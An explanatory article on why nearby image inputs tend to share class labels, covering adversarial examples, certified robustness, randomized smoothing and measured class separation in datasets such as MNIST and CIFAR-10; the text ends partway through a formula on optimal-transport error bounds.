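# Why nearby inputs tend to share a class label, and how randomized smoothing relies on it

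## Inputs as points, class labels and adversarial perturbations

Image classification assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Two pictures that differ slightly usually show the same thing, so they have the same label. Class locality is an umbrella term for this tendency of nearby inputs to share a label. Machine learning researchers often assume it, and often don't specify how close the inputs must be.

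Randomized smoothing, which took its present form in 2018 and 2019, classifies a picture by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. From the size of the majority, one can compute a distance and prove that no smaller change to the picture will alter the vote's outcome. The proof assumes nothing about pictures or what they show, but whether a vote can be both correct and lopsided depends on how the classes are arranged. If pictures of cats and dogs were closely intermingled among all possible pictures, noise would mix them up and no voting method could separate them. The method's usefulness therefore depends on where the classes lie.

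### Pictures as points, and the distance between them

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A computer stores each grey pixel as one number and each colour pixel as three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (fully lit). An image is then a list of numbers of fixed length d, which gives the position of a point in a space of d dimensions, just as two numbers give a position on a map. Input space is the set of all such points. For images it is a cube with sides of length 1. Nearly all the points in this cube are meaningless as pictures, and one picked at random looks something like the static on an untuned television.

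Pictures with only two pixels can illustrate distance. Picture A has the values (0.2, 0.5) and picture B has the values (0.5, 0.9), so the first pixel differs by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance between them, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5. The l-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, here 0.4. When pictures are plotted as points in a plane, the points within a given l2 distance of A fill a disc, and the points within a given l-infinity distance fill a square.

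The choice of distance matters little with two pixels but a great deal with many, because small changes add up in the l2 distance but not in the l-infinity distance. If every coordinate moves by the same amount, the l2 distance is that amount times the square root of d. The table gives the resulting distances for the three datasets used for most measurements in the field: MNIST (grey scans of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (thumbnail colour photographs in ten classes, including cats and dogs) and ImageNet (ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, at the size researchers commonly use).

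| Dataset | Pixels | Dimension d | l2 distance from all black to all white | l2 distance if every coordinate moves by 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 28 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 388 | 1.52 |

The smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record is 1/255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change too fine for the camera or the file to register. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

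Neither distance is a good model of human visual perception. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left may sharply change thousands of coordinates without changing what the photograph shows. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore treat correct answers within a small distance of each picture as necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

### Classifiers, boundaries and adversarial examples

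A classifier assigns a label to every point of input space, including points that are only random static. This divides the space into regions, one or more per label, and the decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet. For example, suppose a classifier labels a two-pixel picture "bright" if its pixel values sum to more than 1 and "dark" otherwise, so that its boundary is a diagonal line. Picture A sums to 0.7 and is labeled dark, while picture B sums to 1.4 and is labeled bright. The shortest way from A to the boundary is to raise both pixels by 0.15, an l2 distance of about 0.21, and no smaller l2 change can alter the label. The same calculation works for any linear classifier, meaning one that multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network also has a boundary, but its shape depends on millions of fitted numbers, and no equally simple calculation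 exists for it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this boundary runs very close to ordinary pictures. They used a computer to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would produce a wrong label. They succeeded for every picture and every network they tried, usually with changes that a person could barely see, and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. One of their networks misclassified only 1.64% of new MNIST digits. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (an l2 distance of about 1.6) reduced its accuracy on its own training pictures to zero, while larger random changes of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Under random noise ten times heavier, which made the digits hardly readable, it still classified 51% correctly.

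So the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this using a linear model. If an attacker shifts each of n coordinates by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the weighted sum changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε at 1/255 and n at 150,528, the change is about 590m, as much as switching 590 average coordinates from fully dark to fully lit. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically change the sum by only about 1.5m if the weights are of similar size. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the explanation to apply, and a single step of this kind changed one network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon". Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust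 Training and Certification*, list several rival explanations, including that networks memorise their training images or learn surface statistics instead of shapes, and they regard the question as unsettled.

Classifiers are still vulnerable to small adversarial changes. Progress on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to resist such changes, has levelled off in recent years, according to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that slightly altered images still mislead commercial systems that answer questions about pictures, and calls the problem "still largely unsolved".

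### Why a failed attack is not a proof

The obvious way to test a defence, which is to attack it, can overstate how robust the defence is. The tester searches around each test picture for a small change that produces a wrong answer, then reports the share of pictures for which the search found none. A poor search may miss changes that exist.

That has happened repeatedly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference of that year. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, the quantity a search uses to choose which way to push each pixel. They worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Sometimes a simpler attack is enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence with a published accuracy of 48.4% under attack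 on CIFAR-10. Tripling the search's step size cut this to 26%, running the search for 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeated attempts with a second search method cut it to zero.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. An attack designed for that defence reduced its accuracy to 11%. Attackers also make mistakes. An earlier version of the same evaluation contained wrong results because a bug allowed changes of up to ten times the permitted size. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Failed attacks cannot prove this, however many there are.

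A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer at a given input stays the same under every change up to some size, including changes nobody has thought to try. The certified radius is the distance that the proof covers. It is a lower bound, since the nearest point with a different answer may be farther away. Finding the exact distance is very hard for a large network. None of the exact methods that Cohen and colleagues surveyed in 2019 worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units.

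A certified answer can still be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Every input gets a certificate because the answer never changes, but the classifier is worthless. Similarly, a picture that someone has already tampered with can receive a certificate for its wrong label. Certified methods are therefore usually judged by certified accuracy, which also requires the answer to be correct. Cohen and colleagues define certified accuracy at radius r as the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. This share cannot increase as r grows.

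### Gaussian noise and randomized smoothing

Gaussian noise adds a random number to each coordinate, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The noise level σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of that curve, roughly the typical size of the number. In a picture with d coordinates, the noise moves the picture about σ times the square root of d in l2 distance, which is around 97 for an ImageNet photograph and σ = 0.25. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the noise moves the picture only by about σ, because nearly all of the movement is in other directions.

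The normal distribution function, Φ (phi), turns this into probabilities. Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. Suppose the decision boundary near a picture is flat and lies at a distance of σ. A noisy copy crosses it only if the noise moves the picture more than σ straight towards the boundary, so 84.1% of copies keep their label. If the boundary is 2σ away, 97.7% do. The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, turns probabilities back into distances. If 97.7% of copies keep their label and the boundary is flat, it must be 2σ away.

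Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier, usually a neural network. To label a picture, one adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent label. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. A theorem converts the winning label's share of the vote into a certified l2 radius, whatever the base classifier's internal structure. In practice, one can only estimate that share by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to set a radius, and accepted at most a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. They also had to train the base classifier on noisy pictures, because networks trained only on clean ones could not recognise the noisy copies.

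"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports that on ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.0, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. Even the lighter noise moves an image about 97 units, so the base classifier has to recognise images under a disturbance about two hundred times larger than the certified radius of 0.5.

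### True labels and a classifier's answers

Nearby inputs can share a true label without getting the same answer from a classifier. The true label depends on what the picture shows, but the answer can differ between two networks that learned from the same pictures. These two properties are easy to confuse, and definitions of an adversarial example differ in whether they use the true label. Athalye and colleagues compare the classifier's answer on the altered picture with the true label of the original. Anderson and colleagues compare the classifier's answers before and after the change. The definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original. If it was wrong, a small change that corrects the mistake is adversarial only under Anderson and colleagues' definition.

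Both definitions also assume that the change leaves the true label the same. If a small change turned a picture of one thing into a picture of another, a new answer would not be an error. The assumption is usually safe for changes too small to see. Szegedy and colleagues observed that such changes do not normally alter an image's class, and they had expected a good network to keep its answer too, but it did not. The altered panda still looks like a panda to people, so the true labels near that photograph fit class locality even though the network's answers do not.

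## What it means for nearby inputs to share a label

Class locality can be defined precisely in several ways, none of which implies the others. The strictest is separation. Two classes are separated by a distance D if no two inputs with different labels are closer together than D. Researchers call a dataset r-separated when D is at least 2r, so that balls of radius r around inputs from different classes do not overlap. Separation depends entirely on the closest pair of inputs with different labels, so one nearly identical pair brings D close to zero even if all other such pairs are far apart.

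Nearest-neighbour agreement describes the typical case. It is the share of inputs whose closest other example has the same label. It depends only on how the distances rank, so doubling every distance would double D but leave the agreement unchanged.

Label stability under noise is closest to what randomized smoothing needs. An input's label is stable at noise level σ if, after Gaussian noise of that level is added to the input, the best possible guess at the original label is usually right, given full knowledge of where the classes lie. Stability depends on all the inputs within range of the noise, not only on the closest pair with different labels.

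### The three properties on a line

A dataset can have one of these properties without the others, as six points on a line show. Put class A at 0, 10 and 20, and class B at 4, 14 and 24. The closest A and B points are 4 apart, so the classes are separated by 4. Points of the same class are at least 10 apart, so every point's nearest neighbour has the other label and the agreement is zero. Noise with σ = 1 seldom carries a point past the midpoint between it and its neighbour, and the best guess of a noisy point's original label is right about 98% of the time. With σ = 10, the noisy copies of the two classes overlap almost completely, and the best guess is right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

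Suppose class A has a hundred points at 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, and class B has a hundred points at 100.1, 101.1, ..., 199.1. The separation is only 0.1, because of the points at 100 and 100.1. Those two are also the only points whose nearest neighbour has the other label. A cut at 100.05 labels nearly all noisy copies correctly, even under heavy noise.

| Arrangement | Separation D | Nearest-neighbour agreement | Correct guesses at σ = 1 | Correct guesses at σ = 10 |
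|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved (A at 0, 10, 20; B at 4, 14, 24) | 4 | 0% | 98% | 56% |
| Adjacent blocks of 100 points | 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 96% |

The interleaved classes have forty times the separation of the adjacent blocks, but only the blocks keep their labels under heavy noise. A large separation therefore does not guarantee that a vote over noisy copies will give the correct label.

Separation leads to agreement if the data are dense enough that every input has another example closer than D, because that example must have the same label. On the interleaved line, no two points are closer than 4, so no point has such a neighbor.

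### The smoothness assumption

All three properties rely on an assumption about probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and let η(x) be the probability that input x has label A. η is 0 or 1 for a clear photograph, and in between for a smudged digit that different people read differently. The smoothness assumption is that η changes little between nearby inputs, especially where data are dense.

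The simplest exact version is a Lipschitz condition, which limits the slope of η. For some constant L, the difference between η(x) and η(x′) is at most L times the distance between x and x′. If every label is certain, η differs by 1 between classes, so differently labelled inputs must be at least 1/L apart. This is the same as separation with D = 1/L, and a single differently labelled pair closer than that violates it.

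In 2013, Urner and Ben-David proposed a version that tolerates exceptions, called probabilistic Lipschitzness. When labels are certain, it allows at most a share φ(λ) of inputs to have a differently labelled input within a distance λ, where φ is a function that shrinks as λ does. In the adjacent blocks, the share is 1% at λ = 1, 5% at λ = 5 and 10% at λ = 10. On the interleaved line, it is zero for λ below 4 and 100% for λ of 4 or more. The whole curve of shares therefore gives more information than D, which only shows where the share rises above zero. *Efficient Agnostic Learning with Average Smoothness* (2023) lists probabilistic Lipschitzness among many measures of smoothness that statisticians have used, all meant to capture the idea that slowly changing functions are easier to learn.

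The curve also bounds how often an input and its nearest neighbour have different labels. When they do, either the neighbour is farther than λ away or the input has a differently labelled input within λ. The rate of disagreement is therefore at most φ(λ) plus the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour is farther than λ away. With more data, that share falls, and one can choose a smaller λ.

### From nearest neighbours to semi-supervised learning

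The nearest-neighbour rule is the most direct use of the smoothness assumption. It gives each new input the label of the closest stored, labelled example. Fix and Hodges analysed rules of this kind in technical reports in 1951 and 1952. Cover and Hart published the best-known result in 1967, which is that with unlimited examples, the rule's error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. Cover (1982) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that, in this sense, the nearest neighbour holds half the information about the label that an infinite sample contains.

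The argument uses smoothness to show that a new input and its nearest neighbour have nearly the same η. This holds if η is continuous at the new input, because with unlimited examples the neighbour is very close to it. Their labels are then like two independent draws with the same probabilities, so they differ with probability 2η(1 − η). The best possible classifier picks the more likely label and errs with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller. If η is 0.9, the best classifier errs 10% of the time and the nearest-neighbour rule 18%. If η is 0 or 1, the label is certain and both error rates are zero.

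Later proofs dropped the continuity condition but still assume unlimited data. With a finite number of examples, how quickly the error falls depends on smoothness. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (2026) studies methods that estimate a number, such as η, by averaging over the nearest examples. If the function satisfies a smoothness condition, which ordinary Euclidean geometry alone does not guarantee, the error bound for n examples in d dimensions shrinks like n to the power −2/(d + 2). Halving this bound takes 4 times as many examples in 2 dimensions, 64 times as many in 10 dimensions and about 10¹¹⁸ times as many in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit. Smoothness in pixel space alone therefore cannot explain why a few tens of thousands of digits are enough to learn from.

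Researchers in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, needed a stronger assumption for a different reason. Unlabelled examples show only where inputs lie, so they can help only if those positions carry information about the labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) therefore applies the smoothness assumption mainly to dense regions. Under this assumption, two inputs close together in a dense region should have similar labels. Applying this from neighbour to neighbour implies that even distant inputs probably share a label if a path through dense data connects them. In sparse regions, the label may change abruptly.

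Chapelle and colleagues describe three variants:

- Under the cluster assumption, inputs in the same cluster are likely to have the same label. A class may still consist of several clusters.
- Low-density separation is the same idea applied to the decision boundary, which should run through sparse regions. A boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two.
- Under the manifold assumption, the data lie roughly on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than input space. If someone tilts a handwritten 7 gradually, for example, the resulting images trace out a curve, although each has 784 coordinates.

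Under the manifold assumption, a method can avoid the impossible sample sizes by measuring distance along the surface where the data lie. If that surface has ten dimensions, the factor is 64 rather than 10¹¹⁸. However, distance along the surface can differ greatly from straight-line distance, and an l2 certificate covers only inputs that are close in straight-line distance.

*A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (Pour and Ben-David, 2025) treats similarity of close points, clusters with uniform labels and Lipschitz labelling rules as separate kinds of prior knowledge. Its learning method can use any of them without being given the relevant parameters in advance, such as how close two points must be to count as similar.

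### Reasons to expect locality in images

A label such as "cat" depends on coarse structure, such as the outline of the head and ears, which covers many pixels. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog requires changing many of those pixels by a lot, which adds up to a large l2 distance. Even turning one handwritten digit into another takes a fair amount of ink. Closing the top of an open 4 to make a 9, with a stroke six pixels long and two wide, switches 12 pixels from dark to lit, an l2 distance of about 3.5. That is roughly twice the average size of the changes Szegedy and colleagues used to fool their MNIST network.

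That is a good reason to expect separation but a poor reason to expect nearest-neighbour agreement, because the l2 distance counts background pixels as much as any others. Adding 0.2 to every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph moves it by 11.1. Changing a patch of 10 × 10 pixels by 0.5 in every colour, which might replace an animal's head, moves it by 8.7. So a brighter copy of a cat photograph can be farther from the original than a picture of some other animal in the same setting.

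Sensor noise and image compression give another reason to expect nearby images to share a label. Two photographs of the same scene, taken a moment apart, differ in their sensor noise, and compressing either one changes its pixels again, but the picture still shows the same thing. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 is hardly visible, but it moves an ImageNet photograph by about 3 in l2 distance, so every photograph has a vast number of possible neighbours at that distance with the same label. These neighbours all lie in random directions, though, and the label could in principle still change in some rare direction that random noise almost never produces, as a network's prediction does. This argument therefore supports label stability under noise but does not establish separation.

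Labels come from people, and a person who cannot see any difference between two images will give them the same label, apart from mistakes. This holds for any invisible change, whether random or adversarial.

However, the argument leads to a contradiction if it is applied to every possible pair of images. If a photograph of a cat is faded into one of a dog in 255 equal steps, no pixel changes by more than 1/255 in any step, so each image looks the same as the one before it. But the first image is labelled "cat" and the last "dog", so somewhere in the sequence two nearly identical images must get different labels. Class locality therefore cannot hold throughout input space. It can hold for a dataset only if such in-between images are rare or missing in it.

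In-between cases do seem to be rare in the usual datasets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, remark that some dogs may well look like cats, but that standard image datasets are clean and mostly lack such pictures. Such cases may be rare in the world itself. Chapelle and colleagues give the example of a digit halfway between 0 and 1, which would look like a very elongated zero and which hardly anyone would write. Alternatively, the people who compile a dataset may pick clear examples and discard those on which labellers disagree. Cases that are rare in the world will also be rare among the pictures a system receives in use, but cases that curators removed may turn up there. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

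Chapelle and colleagues also argue that the existence of classes suggests few inputs lie between them, since people would hardly have divided a densely populated continuum into different kinds. This is plausible for cats and dogs or for digits, but people do divide continua when the division is useful. Ripe and unripe fruit shade into each other, as do mild and severe cases of a disease. With labels like these, we should expect many inputs near the boundary, and a curator who removed them would remove the cases that matter most.

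### The no-free-lunch objection

None of these reasons follows from logic alone. According to the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, all learning methods have the same accuracy on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible labelling. For example, suppose there are ten possible inputs and two labels, and a learner has seen the labels of six inputs. The other four can be labelled in 16 ways, all consistent with what the learner has seen. Any prediction for one of those four inputs is right in exactly eight of the 16 cases, so every learning method has an average accuracy of 50% on them.

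Nearby points tend to share a label in only a tiny fraction of all possible labellings. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label a thousand points in a row with two labels, and the label changes five times or fewer along the row in only about one in 10²⁸⁸ of them. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces* (2011) uses a no-free-lunch argument to rule out learning functions that oscillate arbitrarily, and gives this as a reason for assuming a Lipschitz condition.

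The objection is correct, but it shows only that class locality is an empirical claim. The theorems average over all possible labellings with equal weight, including ones nobody uses, such as labelling a photograph by whether its first pixel's grey level is odd or even. They don't establish whether the labels people actually use change slowly across real pictures.

To find out whether photographs that are close in l2 distance share a label, one has to measure the distances. The accuracy of neural networks on new photographs is evidence only that the labels follow some learnable pattern. Chapelle and colleagues write that nobody could generalise from a finite training set to new cases without assumptions such as smoothness, but the necessary assumption need not be smoothness. The odd-or-even label violates locality as badly as possible, since a change of one grey level reverses it. Yet a learner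 that considers only rules about whether a single pixel is odd or even would probably find the right one from a few dozen examples.

### What separation guarantees

Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier doesn't have to be less accurate to be robust if the classes are separated, because some classifier is then right at every data point and everywhere within a distance r of it. Some researchers had concluded that the trade-off was inevitable, since methods that make a network more robust have often made it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

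For the proof, let each class be the set of all inputs that can occur with its label, and suppose that any two classes are at least 2r apart. The distance can be l2, l-infinity or any other that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The score of an input x for each class is the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. The classifier returns the class with the lowest score.

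Consider an input x whose true class is y, and move it by at most r to a new point x′.

1. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any class changes by at most r, so every score changes by at most 1.
2. Before the move, the score of y is 0, because x itself belongs to y.
3. Before the move, the score of every other class is at least 2, because every other class is at least 2r away.
4. After the move, the score of y is therefore at most 1, and every other score is at least 1.
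5. The classifier still returns y, except perhaps where two scores are exactly 1.

A tie is possible only if x′ is exactly r from x, so the guarantee always holds at smaller distances. Yang and colleagues also state it for a distance of exactly r, but that strictly requires a gap larger than 2r. On the interleaved line, for example, r is 2, and the location 2 is equally far from the A at 0 and the B at 4, so no classifier can give it both labels.

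Their proof has two parts. The first (Lemma 4.1) applies to any classifier that uses class scores, including a neural network. If no score can change by more than 1 within r of an input, and the correct class scores at least 2 higher than every other class, then moving the input by less than r cannot change the predicted class. The second part (Theorem 4.2) shows that the distance scores meet both conditions when the classes are separated.

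The limit on the scores has to hold only near the data. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a classifier that jumps from one answer to another halfway between two examples. Its slope is unbounded at the jump, but its answer is constant around each example. The paper also includes a version of the guarantee for finite datasets, in which a nearest-neighbour classifier's answer is constant around each training example, up to half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples.

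The interleaved line shows that this may be of little use for new inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier that has stored all six points correctly labels every input less than 2 away from any of them. If it labels each point using only the other five, it gets all six wrong. The theorem is about a classifier built from the complete classes, but training supplies only a sample. Yang and colleagues point out that their classifier coincides with the nearest-neighbour rule only when the sample is infinite or the classes are fully known.

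A finite sample cannot establish the premise either. If each class followed a Gaussian distribution, the classes would not be separated, however far apart their centres were, because a Gaussian extends without limit in every direction. Yet inputs near the other class might be so rare that no test set contained one. Yang and colleagues therefore expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets they measured, where the gaps are wide compared with the usual attacks. They do not claim that perfection is possible on every picture that could occur. Some theorems about high-dimensional spaces appear to rule out wide gaps between classes, but they depend on assumptions about how the data are spread.

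Training may also fail to find a good classifier even when one exists. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way. It classified 93.8% of test pictures correctly, but none under an attack limited to an l-infinity distance of 0.031. They trained another on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training. Under attack, it classified about 93% of the training pictures correctly but only 43.5% of the test pictures, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new pictures. Their best result on the test pictures under attack was 52.3%, from combining another robust training method with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

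Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for this shortfall, since the measured gaps between classes are wide enough to allow a better classifier. Better training may not fully solve the problem, however. They cite a construction by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn in which an accurate classifier is fairly easy to compute, but finding one that is also robust takes far more computation, even though one exists.

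## How far apart the classes lie in image datasets

Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house-number digits), and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes such as cats and dogs. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. They used the l-infinity distance and an exact search, which could not miss a closer image.

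The separation D is the smallest distance Yang and colleagues found. An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε can make two images identical only if the images are at most 2ε apart, so D should be compared with 2ε. For the last column of the table, they replaced the real labels with random ones as a control.

| Dataset | Usual attack size ε | Smallest gap between training images | Smallest gap from test to training images | Smallest gap between training images, random labels |
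|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the real labels, every gap is wider than 2ε, ranging from 1.5 times that width on SVHN to 18 times on Restricted ImageNet. In the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels, at least one coordinate differs by 54 of the 255 levels, while the usual attack can change each coordinate by at most 8.

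A single very different pixel is enough to produce a wide l-infinity gap, so such a gap is less remarkable than it looks. Yang and colleagues conclude from the random-label control that real classes are much better separated than random ones. The smallest gaps support this conclusion, but the averages give it little support on CIFAR-10, where the average distance from a training image to the closest one with a different label was 0.479 with real labels and 0.476 with random labels. When ten labels are assigned at random, the closest image with a different label is usually the closest image overall. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is therefore almost as close to some photograph of another class as it is to its nearest photograph of any class. On MNIST the real labels made more difference, with an average of 0.990 against 0.902 for random labels.

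### Duplicates and wrong labels

The gaps for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet depend on leaving out a few images. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, labelled 1 in one place and 5 in the other. Two others are extremely close together, and one of them is a 5 clearly mislabelled as a 1. Yang and colleagues left out three of the 73,257 SVHN training images to get a gap of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet they found three pictures that each appear twice, once labelled cat and once dog, and two other very noisy images.

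Without the cleaning, D would be zero for both datasets. No classifier can label both copies of a conflicting duplicate correctly, but each such pair forces only one error among tens of thousands of images.

This search reveals a wrong label only when a very similar image has a different one. If someone relabelled a typical CIFAR-10 cat as a truck, its closest neighbour would still be about 0.48 away, and D would stay at 0.212. A dataset could therefore have a wide gap and many wrong labels. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) found that wrong labels also make classifiers less robust, and that researchers have no standard way to measure separation in a real dataset.

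Published figures can contradict each other. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives a smallest gap of zero for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, under three distances including l2. That would mean some identical images have different labels. But under the l-infinity distance, it gives a smallest gap of 0.067 between training images and 0.114 from test to training images. Identical images are at distance zero under every distance, so either some of these figures are wrong or they come from different versions of the data.

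### Separated classes with disagreeing neighbours

Park and colleagues also measured nearest-neighbour agreement between test images and training images. The table includes STL-10, a dataset of 96 × 96 pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Dataset | Smallest l2 gap, test to training | Nearest neighbour correct, l2 | Smallest l-infinity gap, test to training | Nearest neighbour correct, l-infinity | Correct by chance |
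|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.775 | 96.92% | 0.812 | 78.92% | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.836 | 35.46% | 0.220 | 18.23% | 10% |
| STL-10 | 12.93 | 28.01% | 0.345 | 11.34% | 10% |

These percentages come from the paper's appendix. A table in the main text has a column headed "Test Accuracy" that contains error rates. For CIFAR-10, it lists 81.77%, while the appendix lists an accuracy of 18.23%.

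MNIST and CIFAR-10 have almost the same l2 gap between classes, but the nearest neighbour has the right label for nearly every MNIST digit and for only about a third of CIFAR-10 photographs. STL-10 has a much wider gap, and its nearest neighbours have the right label even less often. Part of the extra width comes from image size, since an STL-10 image has nine times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, which alone makes l2 distances about three times as long. STL-10 still has the wider gap under the l-infinity distance, where size has no such effect, and its nearest neighbours there have the right label barely more often than chance.

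Separation therefore holds in datasets where nearest-neighbour agreement fails, as it does for the interleaved points on a line. On CIFAR-10, agreement stays low even when the distance is changed. Of the four distances Park and colleagues tried, the sum of absolute coordinate differences gave the highest agreement, at 39.59%. Ordinary networks classify more than nine in ten of the photographs correctly, so the photographs themselves are not too hard to classify.

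### What pixel distances respond to

An experiment in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) helps to explain the disagreement. They computed the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are perpendicular directions in input space, ordered so that the images vary most along the first and least along the last. The first 16 of the 3,072 directions contain about 72% of the variance, so they account for about 72% of the average squared l2 distance between two randomly chosen images.

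Those 16 directions contain little information about the class. An ordinary network given only this part of each image classified about 43% of test images correctly. When Prach and Lampert removed the first 512 directions, only about 2% of the variance remained, but a network trained on the remainder reached about 85%. The l2 distance between two photographs therefore depends mostly on variation that does little to distinguish classes, presumably things like overall brightness and broad areas of colour.

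Relying on small differences between images makes a classifier less robust, because a small attack can erase them. An ordinary network can still get 39% accuracy from the last 1,024 directions, which contain 0.02% of the variance. According to Prach and Lampert, that is too little variance for any robust classification, even of the training images.

### Agreement in learned features

Images share a class with their nearest neighbours far more often once a network has processed them. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, from which its last layer computes the class scores. When Park and colleagues repeated their nearest-neighbour test on the features of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, l2 nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 35.46% to 92.82%, almost the same as the network's own 92.87%. On CIFAR-100, with the sum of absolute coordinate differences as the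 distance, accuracy rose from 19.83% to 74.53%.

So class locality, measured by whether nearest neighbours share a class, can hold in a network's features while largely failing in pixels. This does not make the network robust. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, which barely alters the picture, left every CIFAR-10 test image with a nearest neighbour of the wrong class in feature space. Adversarial training reduced the damage, giving an accuracy of 81.85% on clean images and 48.73% under attack. Two images with similar features may also be far apart in pixel space, where an l2 certificate applies.

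Park and colleagues then designed a training method to make each class compact in feature space and keep different classes apart. Of the seven methods they compared on one network design, it produced the largest minimum gap between classes and the most compact classes on CIFAR-10. But its nearest-neighbour accuracy on clean images was 82.95%, about ten percentage points lower than after ordinary training. Even in feature space, the smallest gap between classes and the width of the widest class are poor predictors of a typical neighbour's label.

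### The lowest possible error under attack

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, computed the lowest error that any classifier could have on a set of images under attack, which is more informative than the smallest gap between classes.

Suppose a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 are at most 2ε apart. An attacker who can move each by up to ε can move both to the point halfway between them. The classifier has to give one answer there, so it is wrong about at least one of the two. If there are 2,000 pictures of each digit and 200 such pairs with no picture in common, every classifier makes at least 200 errors on the 4,000 pictures under this attack, or 5%. Finding as many such pairs as possible gives the best bound. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to match one distribution to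 another. Here the best matching of 3s to 7s is the one with the fewest pairs more than 2ε apart.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, proved that for two equally common classes the lowest error is exactly

½ × (1 − C),

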